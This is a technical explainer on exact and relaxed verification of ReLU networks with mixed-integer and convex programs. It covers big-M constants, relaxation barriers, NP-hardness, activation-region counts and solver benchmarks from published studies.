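The growth also depends on the size of the weights. With a multiplier of c in place of 4, each layer multiplies the error by c/2, so the error shrinks towards zero if c is below 2. *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (Tang, 2022) proves a similar dependence on weight size for a looser relaxation, in which a parallelogram replaces the triangle. Tang considers networks with d neurons in every layer, no biases, and all weights equal to 1/dᵖ. If p is greater than 1, the error vanishes as layers are added. If p is less than 1 and the allowed change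 to the input is large enough, the expected error grows without limit.

In Tang's networks all the weights are positive, so every neuron after the first layer is always active and adds no error. Later layers rescale the first layer's error and the true outputs by the same factor, so the error does not grow relative to the output. The chain of twin neurons is worse in this respect, because its true output stays at 0. Tang also derives a lower bound on the expected error of a single layer at random inputs. Once the allowed change is large enough, this bound rises with the size of the change, the size of the weights, and how evenly a neuron's weights are spread over its inputs.

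### What large constants do to branching

In a deep network, bounds that have grown in this way become the big-M constants. Suppose both constants of a neuron have reached M = 1000. The constraint y ≤ 1000z then permits an output of 1 with z = 0.001. A z this close to 0 would normally indicate an inactive neuron, yet an output of 1 may be ordinary for an active one. Solvers use fractional values to decide where to branch and how to round a relaxed solution to a feasible one, and values like this are unreliable for both. Rounding z down to 0 would change the neuron's output from 1 to 0 and alter the values in every later layer.

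The dual bound also becomes looser. In the earlier profit example, where the true maximum is 0.1, replacing both constants with 1000 raises the bound from 0.25 to 499.85.

Very large constants can even make a solver accept wrong solutions. Solvers treat a value as an integer if it is within a small tolerance of one, often about 0.00001. With M = 1,000,000, a solver would accept z = 0.000001 as 0, although this value of z allows an output of 1. Fang and Serra therefore advise keeping the constants as small as possible.

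For a single neuron, one split removes all the error in the dual bound, however large the constant, but in a network each split removes only part of it. Suppose a network sums the differences within n pairs of twin neurons, and each pair has its own input between −r and r. The true total is 0, but the relaxation allows nr/2. Fixing one binary variable in a pair lowers the bound by r/2 without affecting the other pairs. To prove by branching alone that the total is always below r/2, a solver has to branch on all n pairs along every path, which takes 2ⁿ subproblems, or about a million for 20 pairs. A real solver might detect that the neurons are identical and avoid this work, but it has no such shortcut when they are merely similar.

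### The convex relaxation barrier

Even the linear program is slow to solve for a large network, especially when bounding each neuron's activation requires solving more linear programs. By 2019 many verifiers were therefore using fast approximations to it. These verifiers often failed to prove robustness for images on which no attack succeeded, and it was unclear whether the approximations or the relaxation itself caused these failures.

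*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) showed that the existing methods based on linear relaxations fit into one framework. All replace each nonlinear layer with a convex lower bound and a concave upper bound on its outputs. Some carry linear bounds from layer to layer. Others work with the dual problem, in which every choice of multipliers gives a valid bound and the verifier searches for a good one. Under mild conditions, the best bound from the dual problem equals the best bound from the original problem, so both groups of methods have the same limit. For a ReLU network, this limit is the optimal value of the linear program that uses a triangle relaxation for every unstable neuron.

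They then computed the limit by solving the linear programs exactly. Each hidden neuron needs two programs, one for its lower and one for its upper activation bound. The layers must be processed in order, because the triangles of one layer determine the bounds of the next. Each wrong label then needs one more program, and the whole procedure repeats for each image. The experiments ran on a cluster of 1,000 CPU nodes and used more than 22 CPU-years.

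The networks classified MNIST digits or CIFAR-10 photographs. Some were fully connected, with either one hidden layer of 500 neurons or two of 100, and others were convolutional. Salman and colleagues trained some networks normally, some on adversarial images, and some by minimising a bound computed from the relaxation, which makes a network easier to verify with that relaxation.

The main measure was robust error, the share of test images that the network misclassifies either as they are or after some allowed change. Successful attacks give a lower bound on robust error, and proofs of robustness give an upper bound. The results below are for the MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Pixel values range from 0 to 1, and the limit on the change applies to each pixel. The MILP solver had up to an hour per image.

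| Training | Largest pixel change | Lower bound from attacks | Range left by the MILP | Upper bound from the exact linear program | Upper bound from a fast approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.06% | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| For the relaxation | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

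Solving the linear program exactly lowers the upper bound on robust error only modestly. For the adversarially trained network, the bound falls from 71 to 62 per cent, while attacks succeed on only 16 per cent of the images. Most of this gap comes from the relaxation rather than from weak attacks. The MILP solver proved the network robust on about 66 per cent of the images and the linear program on about 38 per cent, so on at least 27 per cent of the images the network is robust but the relaxation cannot prove it. The evidence is clearer in the first row, where the MILP determines the true robust error to within about three percentage points.

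In a second experiment, Salman and colleagues looked for the largest pixel change that cannot produce an adversarial image. For MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the smallest change at which an attack succeeded was 1.5 to 5 times the largest change that the linear programs could certify. For CIFAR-10 the ratio was 1.5 to 2. Solving the programs exactly took so much computation that these figures come from only ten images per dataset, so they give only a rough estimate of the gap.

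Salman and colleagues call this limit a barrier because an algorithm within the framework, however fast or accurate, can at most match the results in the column for the exact linear program. The last row of the table shows that the barrier matters much less for a network trained to suit the relaxation. For other networks, getting past it requires methods outside the framework. Branching splits the domains of unstable neurons, the formulations of Anderson and colleagues relax a neuron's weighted sum and its ReLU together, and semidefinite relaxations represent the interactions between neurons in a layer. These alternatives have drawbacks of their own, and they are not always tighter. If a layer has only one neuron, for example, the triangle relaxation can be tighter than the semidefinite one.

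### Limits of relaxing several neurons together

A relaxation that handled whole layers at once would remove the error in the twin-neuron example. But Mao and colleagues proved that even the strongest layer-by-layer relaxation, which uses the convex hull of each layer's possible input-output pairs, does not give exact bounds for every network.

The network in their proof needs only one input. Let x lie between −1 and 1, and let the first layer compute u₁ = ReLU(x + 1) and u₂ = ReLU(x). The remaining layers compute

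2|u₁ − 1| + 2|u₂ − 0.5|

which ReLU neurons can do, because |a| = ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a). The smallest value this network can output is 1. At x = −1 the first layer produces (0, 0), and at x = 1 it produces (2, 1). Any convex relaxation of that layer has to include the midpoint, (1, 0.5), where the formula gives 0. No input leads to that midpoint, since u₁ = 1 requires x = 0, and then u₂ = 0. The later layers cannot exclude it because their constraints do not refer back to x. Multiplying the output weights by a constant multiplies the error by the same constant, so it has no upper limit.

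Relaxing several consecutive layers together does not solve the problem either. If a method always treats 90 per cent of a network's layers jointly, one can insert dummy layers that pass their inputs on unchanged until no group of layers that size contains both troublesome parts of the network. The same argument works for every fraction below 100 per cent, and at 100 per cent the relaxation is as hard to compute as the original problem. Mao and colleagues call this the universal convex barrier and have checked their proofs in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics.

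These theorems prove that the bounds are loose for some networks, but not how loose they are for typical ones. They imply that a complete verifier cannot rely on a convex relaxation alone and has to combine it with something like branching. Mao and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, branch and bound never needs more subproblems with the strongest layer-by-layer relaxation than with a single-neuron relaxation, and in one example it needs exponentially fewer. This comparison leaves out the time per subproblem, which is far longer with the stronger relaxation, and finding a version that is fast enough remains an open problem.

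### What semidefinite relaxations add

The constraints y ≥ 0, y ≥ g and y(y − g) = 0 describe the ReLU exactly without binary variables. The last one holds because the output y equals either 0 or the pre-activation g. A semidefinite relaxation makes this equation linear by replacing each product of two variables with a new variable. It then requires the matrix of these products to be positive semidefinite, meaning that the square of any weighted sum of the original variables, computed from the matrix, is at least 0. Since the matrix has an entry for every pair of neurons, it can express relations between neurons that a separate triangle for each neuron cannot.

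The standard version still allows a difference of r/2 between the twin neurons. A stronger version, the doubly non-negative relaxation, gives exactly 0, and a short calculation shows why. Let y₁ and y₂ be the two outputs, and let s₁ = y₁ − x and s₂ = y₂ − x be the matching negative parts. None of these four numbers can be negative, so the stronger relaxation also requires the products y₁s₂ and s₁y₂ to be at least 0. Their sum is

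y₁(y₂ − x) + (y₁ − x)y₂ = 2y₁y₂ − xy₁ − xy₂ = −(y₁ − y₂)²

The last step uses the ReLU equations, which give xy₁ = y₁² and xy₂ = y₂². The left side cannot be negative and the right side cannot be positive, so the two outputs must be equal.

Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026), in *(DNN)^2*, compared the two versions on small networks with random weights, such as one with two inputs and a single hidden layer of ten neurons. The doubly non-negative relaxation matched the exact MILP optimum in all but two instances, whereas the standard one became looser as the networks grew wider or deeper. But the doubly non-negative relaxation is computationally demanding, and in a separate timing test a direct solver ran out of memory on a network with 11 hidden layers of 11 neurons. Zhang and colleagues propose a much faster method that solves a non-convex version of the problem, but its answer is a valid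 bound only if a further calculation certifies it, and so far that calculation involves a semidefinite program as large as the original. It is unknown whether the relaxation remains nearly exact for larger, trained networks.

Proofs of exactness for related methods need strong assumptions. *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* (2026) gives conditions under which a relaxation based on sums of squared polynomials is exact. The network must have a single layer, and each unstable neuron may share inputs with at most one other unstable neuron. In an ordinary fully connected layer, all neurons share the same inputs.

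*SDP-CROWN* (2025) borrows part of the semidefinite approach for verifiers that run on much larger networks. It considers changes that keep an image within a fixed Euclidean distance of the original, so the allowed inputs form a ball. A method that keeps only an interval for each neuron encloses this ball in a box. In n dimensions, the corners of the box are √n times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball, or 28 times for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. *SDP-CROWN* derives linear bounds that hold on the ball but need not hold on the rest of the box. These bounds can be up to √n times tighter, and they are exact for a layer of ReLUs when the ball is centred at zero.

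Multiplying by a weight matrix turns the ball into a tilted ellipsoid, and *SDP-CROWN* encloses that in a larger ellipsoid aligned with the axes. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the tilted shape, which records how the pre-activations vary together. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues tested the method on several networks, some from earlier work by Salman and colleagues. The table gives the share of test images proved robust for a convolutional MNIST network with ordinary training and a CIFAR-10 network with adversarial training.

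| What the verifier keeps | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 3% | 0.5% |
| Intervals, with branching | 29.5% | 12.5% |
| Intervals and an aligned ellipsoid | 42% | 9% |
| Also the tilted ellipsoid | 69% | 39.5% |
| Also the tilted ellipsoid, with branching | 86.5% | 49% |
| Upper limit set by attacks | 98% | 63.5% |

On both networks, the tilted ellipsoid without branching proves more than intervals do with branching. A box fits a ball badly, so the gain should be smaller when the limit on perturbations applies to each pixel separately, as in the experiments of Salman and colleagues. Part of the gain also comes from the new method's greater freedom in choosing the slopes of its linear bounds. Even with branching and up to 150 seconds per image, the method leaves 11.5 per cent of the MNIST images and 14.5 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images undecided.

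## How width, depth and input size raise the cost

The running time of branch and bound is the number of subproblems multiplied by the average time for each. A weak relaxation raises the number of subproblems. Even with the same relaxation, the network's size and shape affect how many activation patterns the solver may have to distinguish and how long each linear program takes.

### The worst case

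If all 1,000 hidden neurons in a digit classifier are unstable, there are up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, complete assignments to search. Real searches examine far fewer. But the problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve it in polynomial time for every network unless P = NP.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) gives a short construction that shows why. It starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values for a set of variables makes every clause in a list true. Each clause joins three statements with "or", as in "a or b or not c". The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 means true and 0 means false. If a variable's input is x, a statement about that variable has the value x, or 1 − x if it contains "not".

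Each clause gets four neurons. Each of the first three computes ReLU(v − 1/2), where v is the value of a different one of the clause's three statements, and has an output weight of 2/3. The fourth computes ReLU(a − 1/3), where a is the average of the three values, and has an output weight of −1.

| True statements in the clause | From the first three neurons | From the fourth neuron | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
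| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 2/3 | −1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | −2/3 | 1/3 |

A true clause adds 1/3 to the output and a false one adds nothing. Rounding every input to 0 or 1 never lowers the output, so with m clauses the maximum is m/3 if some choice of 0s and 1s makes every clause true, and lower otherwise. An algorithm that could quickly maximise the output of such networks could therefore quickly solve 3-SAT.

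The construction has one hidden layer, and no neuron has more than three inputs, so a network need not be deep or densely connected for the problem to be hard. Verification, which must show that no bad input exists, is coNP-hard, the counterpart of NP-hard for such problems. Katz and colleagues proved this for deep networks, and *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) extends it to a single hidden layer with one output. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that approximating the maximum within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard, so accepting an approximate answer does not help in the worst case.

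Exact verification can remain hard even when a network's weights are not perfectly aligned, as they almost never would be after training. Soltanalian adds random noise, with a standard deviation of about 0.0005, to every weight and bias. Unless fast randomised algorithms exist for all of NP, no exact verifier can have polynomial expected running time on every network perturbed in this way. The proof uses formulas that are either satisfiable or leave at least a tenth of their clauses false under every assignment of truth values. The gap in maximum output between these two cases grows in proportion to the number of clauses. The total effect of the noise also grows in proportion, but more slowly, so it almost never changes the answer.

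The theorem does not show that trained networks are usually hard, because an adversary still chooses the network before the noise is added. Small members of the family are not hard. A MILP solver found the predicted maximum for all 18 random formulas tested, which had four to seven variables and produced networks with 72 to 188 ReLUs.

### Dense constraints

In a fully connected network, the constraint that defines a neuron's pre-activation contains every neuron of the previous layer. Take an image classifier with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 500 neurons and 10 outputs:

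| Connections | Number of weights |
|---|---|
| Inputs to first hidden layer | 784 × 500 = 392,000 |
| First to second hidden layer | 500 × 500 = 250,000 |
| Second hidden layer to outputs | 500 × 10 = 5,000 |
| Total | 647,000 |

If no neuron is stable, the program has 1,000 binary variables. The inequalities for the ReLUs contain two or three variables each and add about 7,000 nonzero entries to the constraint matrix, so the weights account for about 99 per cent of the matrix's nonzero entries. If the modeller replaces the variable g with the weighted sum in the inequalities, each hidden neuron's weights appear twice.

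Doubling the width of both hidden layers doubles the number of binary variables but multiplies the number of weights by 2.8, to 1,794,000, because the number of weights between the hidden layers grows with the square of the width. The number of weights also depends on how the neurons are arranged. With the same inputs and outputs, a network with 1,000 hidden neurons in a single layer has 794,000 weights, while one with ten layers of 100 has 169,400.

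Density slows the solver because the simplex method, which it uses for linear programs, repeatedly solves systems of equations with a square matrix called the basis. The method moves between corners of the feasible set, and at each corner the basis contains one column for each variable that the corner determines from the constraints. The solver has to solve these systems to choose the next corner, so it keeps the basis factorised into two triangular matrices. Each move, or pivot, replaces one column and updates the factors, which the solver periodically recomputes from scratch.

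Solving a triangular system takes about one multiplication per nonzero entry. Factorising is more sensitive to density, because it subtracts multiples of one row from other rows. If the rows have few nonzeros, a good ordering preserves most of the zeros, but dense rows quickly replace them with nonzeros. Factorising a completely dense matrix with 500 rows takes about 42 million multiplications, whereas a matrix of the same size with nonzeros only on and next to the diagonal takes about 1,000 operations. The number of operations for the basis of a network program lies between these extremes and depends on which variables the basis contains.

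Sparsity also lets the solver skip work, because changing one variable affects few constraints and the others can be ignored. In a fully connected classifier, changing one pixel can alter every pre-activation in the first layer. Dense columns are also a problem for interior-point methods, the main alternative to simplex. These methods multiply the constraint matrix by its transpose, and a single column with 500 entries can produce a dense 500 by 500 block.

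Branch and bound repeats this work at every subproblem. After fixing one binary variable, the solver restarts from the last corner it reached in the parent subproblem. It may need only a few pivots from there, but each pivot still involves the dense factors. The solver can process 36,000 subproblems in an hour if each takes 0.1 seconds, but only 1,800 if each takes 2 seconds.

The direct evidence that dense constraints slow solvers comes from general MILPs. Fang and Serra cite an experiment by Walter (2014) in which adding a few dense constraints to a model slowed the solver significantly. They also cite Dey and colleagues (2018), who observed that constraints in standard benchmark problems usually have very few nonzero entries. Developers have tuned solvers on such problems for decades, and these problems differ greatly from a program whose weighted sums are all dense.

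### How many activation patterns can occur

2ᴺ counts every combination of neuron states, including many that no input can produce. For a single hidden layer, geometry gives the exact maximum number of combinations that inputs can produce. Each neuron switches on at a boundary, which is a point for one input, a line for two, and a hyperplane in general. Let R(n, d) be the largest number of regions that n hyperplanes can create in d dimensions.

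Suppose n − 1 hyperplanes are in place and we add another. The new hyperplane has d − 1 dimensions, so the old ones cut it into at most R(n − 1, d − 1) pieces. Each piece splits one existing region in two, which gives

R(n, d) = R(n − 1, d) + R(n − 1, d − 1)

With no hyperplanes or no dimensions there is one region. The numbers C(n, i), which count the ways to choose i neurons out of n, follow the same addition rule in Pascal's triangle, and the solution is

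R(n, d) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

For five neurons and two inputs, this is 1 + 5 + 10 = 16, half of the 32 conceivable patterns. Counting line by line gives the same total, since the five lines add 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 regions to the original one. A particular network may have fewer regions. Fang and Serra give an example with five neurons that has 12 regions on the unit square, which can happen because some lines do not cross inside the square.

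More inputs make more patterns possible, as the maximum for five neurons shows:

| Inputs | Possible patterns | Impossible patterns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 26 |
| 2 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 26 | 6 |
| 4 | 31 | 1 |
| 5 or more | 32 | 0 |

A pattern is impossible when its inequalities contradict one another. With one input, a neuron that is active below 2 and another that is active above 5 can never be active together. If both also receive a second input, with different weights, their boundaries become lines that cross, and all four combinations of states occur.

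In wide layers, the maximum number of regions depends heavily on the number of inputs. A layer of 100 neurons has at most 5,051 regions with two inputs and about 2 × 10¹³ with ten. With 100 inputs or more, all 2¹⁰⁰ activation patterns, about 10³⁰, can occur.

Impossible patterns shrink the branch-and-bound search because the solver discards a subproblem as soon as its linear program has no solution. With one hidden layer, the relaxation has no solution whenever the states fixed so far contradict each other, so each level of the search tree has at most one surviving subproblem per region. For 100 neurons and two inputs, this limits the search to about a million subproblems, even if the solver never uses dual bounds to discard any.

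Fang and Serra therefore advise modellers to reduce the number of inputs where they can, for example by dropping one of two highly correlated features, and to worry less about large networks when there are few inputs. A problem with many inputs is not always hard, though, because many of the neurons may be stable, as they are in verification.

### Depth and narrow layers

Additional layers can multiply the number of regions. Let x lie between 0 and 1, and let a layer of two neurons produce

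t = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 0.5)

As x goes from 0 to 1, t rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. If t is the input to an identical second layer, that layer's output rises and falls twice, which makes four linear regions. A third layer makes eight, and ten layers make 1,024. The first neuron in each pair is always active, so the network has only ten unstable neurons, and all 2¹⁰ of their activation patterns occur. Ten neurons in a single layer with one input could produce at most 11 regions.

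This growth requires well-chosen weights. If we multiply each layer's output by 0.4, the first layer's output never exceeds 0.4, so it never reaches the second layer's kink at 0.5. The same is true of every later layer, and the ten-layer network has only two regions. Tong and colleagues cite earlier research showing that networks with typical distributions of weights have considerably fewer regions than the maximum.

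A narrow layer early in the network also limits how many regions every later layer can add. Within one region of the first layer, that layer's outputs are linear functions of the input, so they span at most as many dimensions as there are active neurons. If the first layer has two neurons, a second layer of 100 can split each first-layer region into at most 5,051 parts, whether the network has two inputs or 784. Serra and colleagues named this the bottleneck effect.

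If every hidden layer has n neurons, each layer can multiply the number of regions by at most R(n, d), which grows roughly like nᵈ. With k hidden layers, the total is at most on the order of nᵏᵈ. For a fixed number of inputs and layers, this is polynomial in the width, so listing all the regions and solving a linear program on each takes polynomial time. But the exponent is the product of depth and input size, and for four layers of 50 neurons with two inputs, the bound is already 2.7 × 10¹² regions.

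Froese and colleagues prove that, for networks with a fixed number of layers, no algorithm can avoid having the input size in the exponent of its running time. The proof relies on a standard assumption in parameterised complexity, the theory of how individual features of a problem affect its difficulty. If depth can grow, deciding whether the output is ever positive is NP-hard even for networks with a single input.

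They also concluded that listing the regions is essentially the fastest possible method, assuming the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that 3-SAT requires exponential time. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their AI models had disproved the hypothesis, as AFP reported in *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026). OpenAI checked its proof in Lean, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* (2026). Without the hypothesis, nothing rules out substantially faster methods. The NP-hardness results do not depend on the hypothesis. OpenAI's 3-SAT algorithm is faster than exponential but slower than polynomial, so it leaves the question of P versus NP open.

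### What solver times show

Depth can make a network too hard for a solver even when the network has only two inputs. Plate, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks*, trained 1,080 networks to imitate three standard test functions of two variables, then used Gurobi 11.0.1 to minimise each network's output, with a time limit of 300 seconds. The networks had one to ten hidden layers of 25 or 50 neurons. Among those trained without a penalty on the weights, Gurobi solved none with more than four hidden layers. For Ackley's function, which has many local minima and is the most irregular of the three, it already failed at three layers of 50 neurons.

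Plate and colleagues also compared networks of the same size that differed only in their training. One group was trained with an ℓ₁ penalty and another with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training and so encourages redundancy. Each figure in the table compares these networks with otherwise identical ones trained with neither.

| Training | Solved, with and without the change | Width of activation bounds | Stable neurons | Linear regions | Solver time |
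|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ₁ penalty of 0.001 | 349 and 151 of 360 | 0.009 times | +38 points | 0.28 times | 0.03 times |
| ℓ₁ penalty of 0.0000001 | 287 and 151 of 360 | 0.26 times | +21 points | 1.00 times | 0.28 times |
| 10 per cent dropout | 146 and 217 of 240 | 13 times | −20 points | 4.1 times | 5.8 times |

The networks in each comparison have the same number of neurons, so neuron count cannot explain any of these differences. The number of regions cannot fully explain them either. With the tiny penalty, the number of regions hardly changed but solver time fell by almost three-quarters, probably because the activation bounds were tighter and fewer neurons needed binary variables. The times cover only pairs in which Gurobi solved both problems, so they exclude networks that became solvable only with the penalty.

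Wide, shallow networks can be easier to optimise over. Fang and Serra optimised advertising budgets over networks with 16 inputs, three of them fixed, and two hidden layers of up to 1,000 neurons each. Using Gurobi 9.5.2 on a single thread, they found that solution times rose steadily with network size, but judged a limit of 1,000 seconds sufficient. Their largest networks had 2,000 hidden neurons, whereas a five-layer network with 250 was too hard in Plate and colleagues' experiments. The comparison does not isolate the effect of depth, since Fang and Serra accepted a gap of 1 per cent and had pruned many of their networks heavily.

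The clearest evidence on input size comes from networks with random weights. Tong and colleagues ran Gurobi 10.0.1 with a one-hour limit on networks with 10, 100 or 1,000 inputs and one to three layers of 100 or 500 neurons. They report that Gurobi was very unlikely to prove optimality in any configuration except the smallest, a single layer of 100 neurons with 10 inputs. The same layer with 100 inputs has no more binary variables, but all of its activation patterns can occur. Gurobi still found good solutions for single-layer networks with 1,000 inputs, so the number of inputs hindered proving optimality more than finding good solutions.

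### Numerical trouble

Width and depth together also inflate the big-M constants. Suppose the outputs of a layer of n neurons lie between 0 and u, and the next layer's weights are random with a standard deviation of √(2/n), as is common at the start of training. Adding up the positive weights gives an upper bound of about 0.56√n × u for the next layer. The bound grows by a factor of about 4 per layer at a width of 50 and nearly 13 at a width of 500. Over three layers, it grows by a factor of about 60 in the narrower network and 2,000 in the wider one. Plate and colleagues observed exponential growth of this kind in trained networks. When the constants are that large, the solver's tolerance for near-integer values can let it accept invalid solutions.

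Very small regions cause errors even when the constants are moderate. Twenty layers of the network that computes t divide the interval from 0 to 1 into about a million regions, each about 0.000001 wide. Solvers typically accept constraint violations of about that size, so they cannot reliably determine which region an input belongs to. The slope also doubles with each layer and reaches about a million, so an input error of 0.000001 can change the output by 1.

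Tong and colleagues encountered failures that may have a similar cause. In four cases Gurobi could not solve even the linear relaxation, and such failures were more common in the deeper networks with only 10 inputs. They suggest that those networks have smaller regions, which makes the program more sensitive to rounding. A small input limits the number of activation patterns, but in a deep network it can also make the program harder to solve accurately.

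## Tightening the bounds on each neuron

Tighter activation bounds shrink the triangle relaxation of each unstable neuron. They may also prove that a neuron is stable, so it no longer needs a binary variable. The bounds on each layer depend on those of the previous layer, so tightening one layer's bounds also helps tighten the next.

### Four ways to compute a bound

Interval arithmetic is the method that needs the least computation. To find the upper bound on a pre-activation, it multiplies each positive weight by the largest value its input can take and each negative weight by the smallest, then adds the bias. The lower bound uses the smallest value for positive weights and the largest for negative ones. When each input varies independently within its own range, these bounds are exact in the first layer, but they are usually too wide in later layers.

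Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and a neuron in the second layer receives

ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 1

The pre-activation is |x| − 1, which is never positive. Interval arithmetic gives it a range of −1 to 1, because each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 1, so the neuron appears unstable. Reaching the upper bound would require both ReLUs to output 1 at once, but the first does so only when x = 1 and the second only when x = −1.

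Linear bound propagation avoids this mistake by bounding each ReLU with straight lines instead of fixed numbers. The upper line is the top side of the triangle, so here ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding these gives ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) ≤ 1, so the pre-activation is at most 0. The neuron is therefore always inactive and needs no binary variable. In a deeper network, the method substitutes such lines backwards, layer by layer, until the bound depends only on the network's input, and then takes the worst case over the input's range.

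The line below a ReLU can be αg for any slope α between 0 and 1, where g is the pre-activation. CROWN, a widely used version of the method, sets each slope to 0 or 1, whichever leaves less area between the lower and upper lines. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts all the slopes by gradient descent.

The third method solves two linear programs (LPs) per neuron over the linear relaxation of all the earlier layers. Salman and colleagues used it to measure the convex relaxation barrier. In the example, the first LP also proves that the upper limit is 0. Sosnin and Tsay (2024) explain in *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening* that α-CROWN reaches the same bounds as these LPs if it runs until its slopes converge.

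The last method keeps the binary variables and solves two MILPs per neuron. If they run to completion, the bounds are exact. Solving each MILP is NP-hard in general, but the solver can stop early because its dual bound is a valid activation bound throughout the search. Tjeng and colleagues pointed this out in response to Cheng and colleagues, who had claimed the opposite.

A second example separates the methods more clearly. With the same x, let a neuron receive

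ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) − 0.6

The difference between the two ReLUs never exceeds 0.5, so the pre-activation is at most −0.1. At x = 0.5, however, the triangles allow the first ReLU to output 0.75 while the second outputs 0, which gives 0.15. The upper limits for both examples are:

| Method | ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 1 | ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) − 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 1 | 0.4 |
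| CROWN | 0 | 0.4 |
| α-CROWN, fully converged | 0 | 0.15 |
| LPs | 0 | 0.15 |
| MILPs | 0 | −0.1 |

CROWN does no better than intervals on the second neuron because it gives the line under ReLU(x − 0.5) a slope of 0. The best slope is 0.5, which α-CROWN would find. Only the MILP proves that the neuron is stable.

Computing time rises steeply down the table. Interval arithmetic takes about as long as a few forward passes. A classifier with two hidden layers of 500 neurons needs up to 2,000 LPs, and verification needs a new set for every image. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) warns that this scales badly to deep and large networks, because they need more LPs and each one is bigger. However, the LPs within a layer are independent, so they can be solved in parallel.

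### Stopping once a neuron is stable

Tjeng and colleagues reduced the number of LPs with a scheme they call progressive bounds tightening, which starts with interval arithmetic. If the upper limit is at most 0 or the lower limit is at least 0, the neuron is stable and needs no LP. Otherwise the scheme solves the LP for the upper limit, then solves the LP for the lower limit only if the neuron still appears unstable. In the first example above, intervals give −1 to 1 and the first LP lowers the upper limit to 0, so the second LP is unnecessary.

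Stopping there does not weaken the final program, because a stable neuron needs no big-M constants. They apply the same idea to the labels. If the highest possible score of one wrong label is below the lowest possible score of another, the first can never be the top wrong label, so its bounds need no further tightening.

They removed one part of their verifier at a time to measure what each contributed. They tested it on a convolutional MNIST digit classifier trained for robustness, allowing each pixel to change by at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Times are average seconds per image.

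| Version | Computing bounds | Solving the MILP | Total | Subproblems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full verifier | 3.44 | 0.08 | 3.52 | 1.9 |
| Without progressive tightening | 7.66 | 0.11 | 7.77 | 1.9 |
| Without the restricted input domain | 1.49 | 56.47 | 57.96 | 650 |
| Without asymmetric bounds | 4,465 | 133 | 4,598 | 1,279 |

Removing progressive tightening, so that every neuron beyond the first layer goes straight to LPs, doubles the time and leaves the search unchanged.

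The restricted input domain is the set of images close to the one being checked. Without it, the verifier computes bounds that hold for every possible image and adds the limit on pixel changes only afterwards. It can compute these bounds once and reuse them for every image. The table's total leaves out the 3,593 seconds this took, which is less than half a second for each of the 10,000 test images. Most of the extra time goes into the search, because the wider bounds leave the solver with hundreds of subproblems instead of about two.

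A verifier with asymmetric bounds uses each neuron's lower bound l and upper bound u separately. The version without them uses the larger of −l and u as the magnitude of both bounds, as three of the four earlier MILP verifiers did. This version takes about 1,300 times as long in total as the full verifier, and computing bounds takes up 97 per cent of that time.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. They come from Gurobi 7.5.2 on eight processor cores, and from a single network whose training made it easy to verify. The experiment was a substitute for a direct comparison with the four earlier verifiers, none of which had public code. But it explains why MILP verification suddenly seemed practical. Most of the improvement came from using information about l and u that earlier programs had discarded.

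### Why 107,496 ReLUs were not too many

The largest network that Tjeng and colleagues verified was a residual network for CIFAR-10 photographs with 107,496 ReLUs. The verifier took 15 seconds per image on average and timed out on only 0.31 per cent of them. The table compares this network with five of their MNIST networks. The last column of counts shows how many of the nine wrong labels the bounds alone ruled out.

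| Network and training | ReLUs | Unstable | Labels ruled out | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, adversarial images | 400 | 55 | 4.8 | 3.7 |
| Fully connected, semidefinite bound | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312 |
| Small convolutional, LP-based bound | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.5 |
| Small convolutional, adversarial images | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 136 |
| Large convolutional, LP-based bound | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46 |
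| Residual (CIFAR-10), LP-based bound | 107,496 | 1,906 | 6.9 | 15 |

The two small convolutional networks have identical architectures, but one has 4.5 times as many unstable neurons as the other and takes almost 40 times as long to verify. In the large convolutional network, only 312 of 48,064 neurons (0.6 per cent) are unstable, and it is faster to verify than the fully connected network with 500 neurons.

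These counts are low because the allowed changes are small, at most 8/255 of the pixel range for the residual network, so most pre-activations never reach zero. Training for robustness also lowers them by pushing more pre-activations away from zero. Around a typical image, 89 per cent of the residual network's neurons are always active and another 9 per cent are always inactive.

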